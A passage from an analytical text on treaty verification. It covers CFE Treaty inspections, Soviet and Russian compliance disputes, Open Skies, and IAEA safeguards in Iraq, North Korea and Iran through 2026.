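| Heavy artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

By these figures, the Warsaw Pact had to give up about 13,000 tanks and NATO about 5,000, while neither had to give up any helicopters.

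An alliance could still have threatened an invasion by massing its permitted tanks along one border. The treaty therefore drew four zones, one inside another, with the tightest limits on tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in central Europe. It also set separate limits for the northern and southern flanks, including parts of the Soviet Union. The zone limits did not apply to aircraft and helicopters.

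### Declarations and quotas

Every December each country told the others how its forces were organised, down to the brigade or regiment, and where each unit kept its equipment. A unit or depot that held equipment limited by the treaty generally counted as an "object of verification", and one base could contain several.

The number of these objects in a country determined how many inspections it had to accept. The *Protocol on Inspection* set the quota at 20 per cent of that number for the first 120 days, while other countries checked its starting figures. The quota fell to 10 per cent a year for the three years in which countries destroyed most of their surplus, rose to 20 per cent for another 120 days to check the results, and then settled at 15 per cent a year. No country could use more than half of another's annual quota.

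According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, a team of up to nine inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named a site between one and sixteen hours later. The host then had nine hours to get them there. After a briefing, the inspectors had half an hour to choose which unit to inspect. The host could cover sensitive equipment or close off a building, but it had to declare whether any weapons limited by the treaty were inside. If there were, it had to satisfy the team that there were no more than it had declared.

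Hosts and inspectors often disagreed about where a site ended. In July 1993, an American team inspecting a tank regiment at Praslavice in the Czech Republic received a diagram showing only the regiment's own fenced area, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*. The Czechs said the other fences on the base served a different purpose. The United States held, in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, that the outermost boundary defined the site. The team leader recorded an ambiguity and finished the inspection.

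A country could also request a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites, which the INF Treaty never allowed. But the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurances that the area held no limited equipment. Challenge inspections also counted toward the overall quota and could make up only a limited share of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States led 116 inspections of declared sites and only 16 challenge inspections up to March 1996.

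### What a quota can detect

Suppose a country declares 100 sites, keeps undeclared equipment at five of them, and receives ten inspections at sites chosen at random. The first inspection has a 95/100 chance of missing all five, the second a 94/99 chance, and so on down to 86/91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.58, so the inspectors have about a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five sites.

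Each extra visit helps, but less than the one before. Fifteen visits raise the chance to 56 per cent, and twenty raise it to 68 per cent. Ten random visits a year for three years raise it to 80 per cent if the country doesn't move the equipment.

Good intelligence helps much more. If satellite photographs narrow the search to 20 sites that include all five, ten visits chosen at random from those 20 have a 98 per cent chance of reaching at least one. The chance is still 89 per cent if the list includes only three. But if the list includes none of them, all ten visits are wasted, so a government that doubts its intelligence has reason to keep some visits for sites chosen at random without using the list.

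The same percentages also make detection more likely in a large country. If it has 1,000 sites, hides equipment at 50 and receives 100 random inspections, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of those 50 is above 99 per cent. As with New START's missile inspections, such a quota is more likely to expose widespread cheating than a few dozen tanks hidden at one base.

These figures give the chance that inspectors will reach a site where the country is cheating, not the chance that they will find the equipment, because the country can move tanks in the hours between when inspectors name a site and when they arrive. The figures also exclude equipment at places the country never declared, which inspectors could reach only through challenge inspections.

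### Destruction and the totals

Inspections of destruction had no quota, and the host could not refuse them. Each site that destroyed or converted weapons kept a register of serial numbers. Inspectors could copy the numbers or mark the vehicles beforehand, then return to check that the same vehicles had been cut up or converted.

The Acronym Institute reports that by November 1995, when the 40 months allowed for reductions ended, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons and carried out some 2,300 inspections. The parties reported more than 58,000 reductions by May 1996. The Arms Control Association gives a lower figure of 52,000 for 1992 to 2008, perhaps because it counts voluntary cuts separately. It reports about 6,000 inspections through 2008. All the inspection totals are approximate because many eastern countries did not record their visits in a common database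 until June 1994.

The treaty did not cause all of these cuts. American holdings in Europe fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1995, but the Federation of American Scientists' history attributes much of the withdrawal to the Gulf War and to post-Cold War cuts in the armed forces. Russia cut its forces largely for economic and political reasons. Compliance that demanded so little of governments fits the selection argument of Downs and his colleagues. The treaty's effect is clearer in the inspections, because neither alliance would have opened its tank regiments to the other without it.

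### Weapons moved beyond the Urals

The first disputes began the day before the signing, when delegates exchanged their declarations in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks west of the Urals, down from the 41,580 it had declared in July 1988. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet Union had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons of all kinds.

Most of the missing weapons were east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) said that the Soviet Union had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east since January 1989. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent Washington detailed figures a month before the treaty was signed. By January 1991 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy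 to 2,000 or 3,000 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Moving the weapons was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. But Moscow would have had to destroy most of them if it had left them in place, and NATO thought the move violated the spirit of the talks. In June 1991 the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the remaining weapons in sets that could quickly equip whole military formations. The pledge was political and not legally binding, and it allowed no inspections, but Moscow promised to leave enough evidence of the destruction for satellites to photograph.

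Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the treaty's Joint Consultative Group that his government could not afford to finish destroying the weapons, and that the weather had already ruined them. In 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to display the vehicles with their hatches open and let foreign experts examine them. When it became clear that Russia might miss that deadline too, NATO let it temporarily count up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in place of tanks. Russia finished destroying the tanks about twelve years after the original pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

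Most of this fits Chayes and Chayes's account of managed compliance. Russia lacked money, the other parties gave it time and allowed a substitute, and it eventually did what it had promised. But the other parties had already accommodated Russia by accepting a promise that covered only about a quarter of the weapons it had moved.

### Tanks for the navy

In a second surprise, the Soviet declarations showed that Moscow had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created a new coastal defence force. Together these units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Moscow had also given 1,791 armoured vehicles to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded nuclear missiles. Soviet diplomats argued that none of this equipment counted, because the treaty did not cover naval forces and the rocket forces' vehicles were for internal security.

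The number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, partly because of the earlier movement east. The inspection quota was 20 per cent of that number, so it came to fewer than 200 inspections in the opening period instead of about 300.

In December 1990 American negotiator James Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the naval claim "over my dead body". This time the United States imposed a penalty as well as arguing. On 14 February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. When the new Soviet foreign minister asked him to reconsider, Baker replied that 22 countries had signed the treaty and only one had changed the rules.

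In late May Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff to Washington with an offer. The naval and coastal units would keep their weapons, but Moscow would count those weapons and cut an equal number elsewhere. Half the tanks and artillery in this extra cut would come from east of the Urals, and Moscow would convert 753 of the armoured vehicles to a type the treaty did not limit. The rocket forces' vehicles would have their own limit outside the main total. The naval and coastal units would be open only to challenge inspections. At The Hague on 18 June the Soviet Union set out these terms in a legally binding statement, which the other 21 parties accepted.

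The enforcement model explains this dispute better than the managerial one. Months of explanation and personal appeals achieved little, and Moscow gave way while the United States was withholding something the Soviets wanted. But the Soviet government was also losing power at home during those months, so the effect of the American threat is hard to isolate. Moscow conceded on the numbers but kept routine inspectors out of the units, helped by treaty wording that opened only units in the land, air and air defence forces to routine inspection.

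Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained that Washington and Moscow were settling a treaty of 22 countries between themselves.

### Russia and the flanks

Gorbachev had accepted the flank limits for the Soviet Union, which collapsed a year later. Russia inherited only part of the Soviet allowance. In the military districts around Leningrad and the northern Caucasus, it could keep 700 tanks, 1,280 artillery pieces and 580 armoured vehicles in active units, plus others in storage. Meanwhile, its army was coming home from eastern Europe. In June 1993 Defence Minister Pavel Grachev said that the limits had to change, and war in Chechnya, in the northern Caucasus, soon strengthened his case. Ukraine was the only other party with similar limits on where it could keep weapons within its own territory.

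Russia still had too much equipment in the south when the reduction period ended on 17 November 1995, and all 30 parties at the time joined in a statement that it was not in compliance. Six months later, at a review conference in Vienna, they agreed to apply the original limits to a smaller flank zone, set higher limits for Russia in the old, larger zone, and give it three more years to comply. Russia's overall ceiling stayed the same. The Independent, a British newspaper, called this a concession to the Russians.

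Russia's neighbours had reason to object, because the change let Russia keep more weapons near them. Moldova, Georgia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine all expressed serious reservations before the agreement entered into force in May 1997, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*, Feinstein (1997) told the Senate that she found it "deeply troubling" to reopen a treaty because one party was reluctant to keep it, but she accepted that the break-up of the Soviet Union could justify revising one. The Senate approved the agreement unanimously.

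Of the three disputes, this was the clearest case of accommodating a strong party. Russia had a reasonable complaint about limits written for another country, and revising a rule when circumstances change is a standard managerial remedy. But Russia broke the limit before the others relaxed it, then exceeded the relaxed limit too, while calling the excess temporary. A weaker country might not have received the same treatment. The other parties gained Russia's continued participation in declarations and inspections, which lasted another eleven years.

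### The adapted treaty and the Russian exit

The treaty still set its ceilings by alliance, although one of the alliances had dissolved in 1991 and some of its former members were joining the other. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version that gave each country its own ceiling and capped the ground equipment, domestic and foreign, on its territory. The adapted version also required the host government's advance consent for any foreign forces.

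The adapted treaty never entered into force. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified it, and Ukraine approved it but did not deposit its ratification documents. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia met the new limits and kept its promises to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected that four new NATO members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, had no treaty limits, since they could not join the treaty until the adapted version was in force.

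In 1991 the United States won concessions by withholding ratification. The same tactic failed in the 2000s, probably because Russia cared more about its position in Georgia and Moldova than about the treaty. On 12 December 2007 Russia suspended its participation, ending its data exchanges and inspections, although the treaty allowed only withdrawal, not suspension.

Neither side was close to its overall ceiling by then. In January 2007 NATO's members held 61,281 weapons against a limit of 101,697, and Russia held 23,266 against 28,216. The immediate loss was therefore information rather than protection against a build-up that Russia was already planning.

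NATO members kept applying the treaty to Russia for almost four years, giving it data while receiving none. Talks on a new framework stalled in 2011 over the rule that a host country must consent to foreign forces, and over Russia's refusal to resume compliance with the original treaty. That November the United States stopped accepting Russian inspections and stopped sending Russia its data, and it expected many of its allies to do the same. It kept carrying out the treaty with everyone else. This mild, reciprocal penalty did not bring Russia back to the treaty.

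Russia announced its withdrawal in May 2023, fifteen months after invading Ukraine, and left the treaty on 7 November. The same day, the United States and its NATO allies announced that they would suspend their participation from 7 December. The suspension allowed them to move more forces to the northern and southern flanks and to stop telling countries close to Russia where their forces were.

### Open Skies

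The CFE negotiators expected a later agreement to provide for aerial inspection. The Open Skies Treaty, which 25 NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in March 1992, let members fly observation aircraft over one another's whole territory at short notice. It did not limit any weapons. Each country had one quota for flights it had to accept and another for flights it could make. The aircraft were unarmed, representatives of the observed country flew on board, and the cameras could show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures, which mattered most to countries without their own spy satellites. Members could also discuss the pictures openly without revealing a secret source.

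The treaty entered into force in 2002. The United States later accused Russia of violating it, particularly by restricting flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. It also questioned whether the treaty served American security, and withdrew on 22 November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia left in December 2021, arguing that the American exit had upset the treaty's balance and that America's allies might pass pictures of Russia to Washington. The remaining members can still fly over one another, but not over the United States or Russia, the two countries whose forces concerned them most.

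### Conventional verification in 2026

No conventional arms treaty now gives NATO countries a right to inspect Russian tank units or photograph them from the air. The main instrument left is the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments that European countries, the United States and Canada first adopted in 1990 and have revised several times. It commits them to exchange information on their military forces every year, accept up to 15 visits a year to check this information, give notice of large exercises, and allow short inspections. These measures can still work between governments that want to use them, but Russia largely stopped taking part after it invaded Ukraine.

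Western governments therefore count Russian equipment mainly with satellites and other intelligence, as they did before 1990. Commercial satellites also photograph Russia's open-air tank depots, so private researchers can publish their own counts. But photographs miss tanks kept under a roof, and they are often poor evidence of whether the rest still run.

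## Nuclear inspections in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Satellites are less useful for monitoring nuclear material than for monitoring tanks. Enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb fits in a few small containers, and a country may have it for a lawful purpose, such as fuelling a research reactor. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets its members use nuclear energy, but all except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept safeguards. These are the accounting, sensors and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country does not divert nuclear material to weapons.

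*Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) finds that outright violations of treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are rare but can seriously damage the treaty concerned. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors has found Iraq, North Korea and Iran in breach of their safeguards agreements.

### Accounting for nuclear material

A plant under safeguards keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a bank keeps accounts of money. The operator records every delivery and shipment, and about once a year measures what is actually there. Any gap between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

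material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A hypothetical plant that starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should end with 550 kg. If it measures 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Inspectors check the books, count the containers, and weigh or sample some of them, so that the operator cannot just report the expected amount.

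The result is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks inside pipes. In a large plant, the errors can be larger than the amount of material needed for a bomb. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has a margin of error of 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon.

The agency calls that amount a significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, which is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it is measured by the content of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg in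 less enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors also have to find a diversion soon enough for others to react. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's reasoning that detection should take about as long as turning the material into weapon parts. The agency assumes that the country has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made the rest of the bomb. It therefore aims to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency's approach resembles the old American standard of "adequate" verification, but it defines "significant" and "timely" with numbers.

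Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records what moves in or out of a store. The agency calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors have to measure everything again only if the record is broken, and if someone has moved the material, they must first find out where it went.

### Correct and complete declarations

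All of this tests whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is there. Determining whether the declaration is complete is harder, because inspectors have no records to check for an undeclared plant.

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment and bomb design at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found large machines for enriching uranium electromagnetically, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient.

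Even the nuclear fuel Iraq had declared was less secure against diversion than the accounts suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a single bomb. The war stopped the work. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing on a routine visit, but they came only about every six months and might have been too late. They learned of the plan only in 1995.

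The IAEA concluded from events in Iraq, and later in North Korea, that it had to look for undeclared material as well as check what governments declared. It could make some changes under existing agreements. In 1995, according to the US Department of Energy (2021), its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. Other changes needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each country can adopt in addition to its safeguards agreement.

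A country with an Additional Protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can identify uranium particles on them that are too small to see. The country may use managed access to protect commercial secrets. The agency can also ask to take samples at a place the country has not declared, but the country may offer another way to answer the agency's questions.

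If a country has both agreements and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) calls this the "broader conclusion". Adopting the protocol is voluntary, however, and a government that is hiding nuclear activity has the most reason to refuse.

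### Disarming Iraq

Iraq faced unusually strong coercion over its weapons after 1991. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges over 150 km, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle everything except the nuclear work, which it gave to the IAEA. Countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

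The inspectors had the right to go anywhere without warning, fly over the country and destroy any banned items they found. Iraq formally accepted these powers but resisted their use. In June 1991 soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a base. That September Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about the bomb programme. Iraq gave way both times after the Security Council backed the inspectors. By the late 1990s UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

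UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological programme partly by tracing imports. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, far more than its hospitals could use, and inspectors could not find some 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. Weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents.

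Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998, after objecting to American inspectors and to searches of presidential palaces. The inspectors left in December, hours before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for four years. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's leaders, which lent some support to Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. Revill and colleagues warn that ad hoc arrangements are easier to attack when political tension rises. UNSCOM is a good example, because it relied on experts and equipment lent by governments. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), employed its own staff.

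In November 2002 the council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, while American forces gathered in the Gulf. Iraq let the inspectors back in. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months and found no stockpiles, but it judged that one type of missile flew farther than allowed, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the council the same day that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

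The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and its nuclear programme had ended the same year. American troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions, according to a count the *New York Times* published in 2014, but these dated from before 1991 and many were corroded.

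### What the coercion achieved

The Survey Group's findings suggest that sanctions changed Saddam's policies, though Antonia Chayes doubted this in 2006. The group concluded that his main aim was to get the sanctions lifted, that he gave up his weapons to achieve this, and that he hoped to rebuild some of them later. The evidence about his motives comes largely from interviews with him and his officials in captivity, so it is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. But an oil embargo, intrusive inspections and the memory of a lost war kept a determined government from rebuilding its arsenal for twelve years, which is a strong result for the enforcement model.

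The coercion did not make Iraq tell the whole truth, partly because of how it was designed. A penalty encourages compliance only if it ends when the country complies. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam could reasonably conclude that full disclosure would gain him little, and the Survey Group found that he also wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. Ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm from the sanctions, even after 1996, when the United Nations let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine.

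Force had mixed results too. The threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq in 2002, after years of resolutions had failed. But the 1998 bombing had ended inspections for four years, during which governments relied on guesses and on defectors, some of whom lied.

### Proving that nothing is left

Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, and with them the best evidence that it had disarmed. Inspectors could then only compare old records. In January 2003 Blix described an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 in those years. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Blix called them unaccounted for, which left open whether they existed. American officials cited such gaps as signs of a hidden arsenal.

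Fruitless searches persuade people to different degrees, depending on what they believed beforehand. As an invented example, suppose that inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of finding a stockpile if there is one, and they find nothing. A government that was 90 per cent sure of the stockpile should now be 73 per cent sure, because

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.73.

A government that began by putting the chance of a stockpile at 50 per cent should lower it to 23 per cent, while the more suspicious government, having seen the same inspections, still thinks the stockpile probably exists. If further searches raise the chance of detection to 99 per cent and still find nothing, the more suspicious government's estimate should fall to 8 per cent. This is the best argument for the extra months Blix wanted, though officials who expected Iraq to hide things well would have put the chance of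 detection much lower.

A government's cooperation can make its declarations easier to believe, as it did in South Africa. The country joined the treaty in 1991, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. The government gave the IAEA years of operating records from its enrichment plant and let inspectors go wherever they asked. Inspectors could not account for every gram of uranium there either, but they found no reason to doubt the declaration. Similar gaps had looked like concealment in Iraq because its government had lied earlier, but South Africa's openness made them look like ordinary measurement error.

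### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. IAEA samples pointed to several separations over three years, so North Korea had probably made more. In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separations. These would have been special inspections, which the standard agreement allows and which Revill and colleagues count among the underused tools. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. The IAEA describes safeguards as an early warning and a trigger for responses by others. Here the warning came early, but China opposed sanctions and the United States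 feared a war. Under a deal with Washington in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA seals and cameras in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal put off inspection of the waste sites for years. The freeze held until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

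### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's dispute with the IAEA began in 2002 with allegations of secret nuclear work. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that the agency investigated for more than three years before its board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The council adopted six resolutions, which required Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not.

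In July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for a power station, and could keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. For ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, out of about 19,000 it had installed. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium. In return the other governments lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough uranium for one weapon, up from two or three months.

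Iran agreed to apply an Additional Protocol and to accept monitoring that went beyond it. Instruments continuously measured the enrichment level of uranium in the pipes, electronic seals detected tampering, and inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily. The agency was also to monitor the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and the output of uranium mines and mills for 25. These last two measures were aimed at undeclared plants, since to run one Iran would have needed a secret supply of uranium and secretly made centrifuges as well as a secret building.

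The deal set deadlines for access to undeclared places. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. If they had not agreed within 14 days of the request, a joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough for a decision, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could overrule Iran, Russia and China.

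Critics objected that 24 days would be long enough to clean up a site. They were probably right about paperwork and small equipment, but uranium is much harder to remove. In 2020 Iran kept the agency out of two suspected old sites for about seven months, and samples taken afterward still contained particles of processed uranium. But the agency had requested access under the Additional Protocol, and neither it nor the other parties used the commission's deadlines to shorten the wait.

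Any party could also complain that another was not keeping the deal. The joint commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint, and then the foreign ministers had another 15. A panel of three could give a non-binding opinion, either alongside the ministers' review or instead of it, and the commission then had five days to consider that opinion. If the complaining country was still unsatisfied and thought the failure was significant, it could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

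A notification started the procedure known as snapback. United Nations sanctions normally need a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a notification unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto the return of sanctions, while the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to keep them lifted. The process from complaint to sanctions could take as little as 65 days.

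The Iran deal's procedure for handling violations cleverly combined the managerial and enforcement models. Iran had several chances to explain itself or correct a mistake, and if it did neither, it faced a penalty that friendly governments could not block. But the penalty was all-or-nothing, which made it hard to use for a small violation. It also worked only against Iran. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying too.

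### The American exit and Iran's response

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. The sanctions also penalised foreign companies that did business with Iran, so most European firms left and Iran lost much of what it had gained.

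Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would drop its commitments in stages, 60 days apart, unless the Europeans made up for the American sanctions. It exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile in July and the enrichment limit a few days later, then the limits on advanced centrifuges, on its underground plant at Fordow and on the number of centrifuges. Iran said each step was reversible. The IAEA confirmed each breach, so the other parties knew what Iran was doing, but they couldn't agree on how to respond. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but kept extending the deadlines. In August the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, and nearly all the Security Council's members answered that it could not invoke a deal it had left.

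In 2021 Iran began to cut back the monitoring as well. That February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new facilities, which the agency regards as a legal duty under the safeguards agreement. In April Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has reached.

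On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain signs of nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The finding was not based on the enrichment limits, which were part of the 2015 deal. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning.

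### Strikes and snapback

The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks continued until 24 June. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also ended the inspections, as the IAEA withdrew its staff for safety and Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA replied that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances.

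Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback by notifying the Security Council on 28 August 2025, before their right to use it was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later Russia and China tried to postpone the matter but failed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) treats the six old resolutions as back in force from 28 September. Russia, China and Iran called the move legally and procedurally flawed and refused to recognise it.

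The snapback procedure worked as its drafters intended but did not restore Iran's compliance. This was partly because the United Nations measures added little to the harsher sanctions the United States had been applying since 2018, and partly because China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, did not accept them. Snapback also left the Europeans with nothing further to threaten, so Iran had less reason to hold back.

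On 9 September 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites. On 20 November, the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026, Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

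### How much uranium is missing

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the first strikes began, and had verified 432.9 kg of it. To convert this into significant quantities, we need the weight of the uranium-235 it contains:

432.9 kg × 0.60 = 259.7 kg of uranium-235

259.7 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.4 significant quantities.

The full estimate of 440.9 kg gives 10.6 weapons. Both figures are slightly too high if some of the uranium was below 60 per cent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* similarly says the uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons takes much less work than reaching 60 per cent, but Iran would still need working centrifuges.

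Iran also had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent. That is over 13 times as much uranium, but it contained at most 301 kg of uranium-235, or about four significant quantities of 75 kg each.

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the 60 per cent material is. The agency believes that more than 200 kg, or nearly five significant quantities, remains at one site. In February 2026, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments thought most of the stock had survived. Commercial satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The pictures couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to go in, but Iran refused.

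Before the strikes, Iran was enriching uranium to a level with no convincing civilian use, and inspectors knew roughly how much it had. Afterwards, Iran had lost most of its known capacity to enrich, but inspectors had lost track of the uranium. Which situation is more dangerous depends on whether Iran has a secret plant, which the agency can no longer judge.

### Access in late 2026

In June 2026 the board told Iran, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), to declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it. Iran did neither. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

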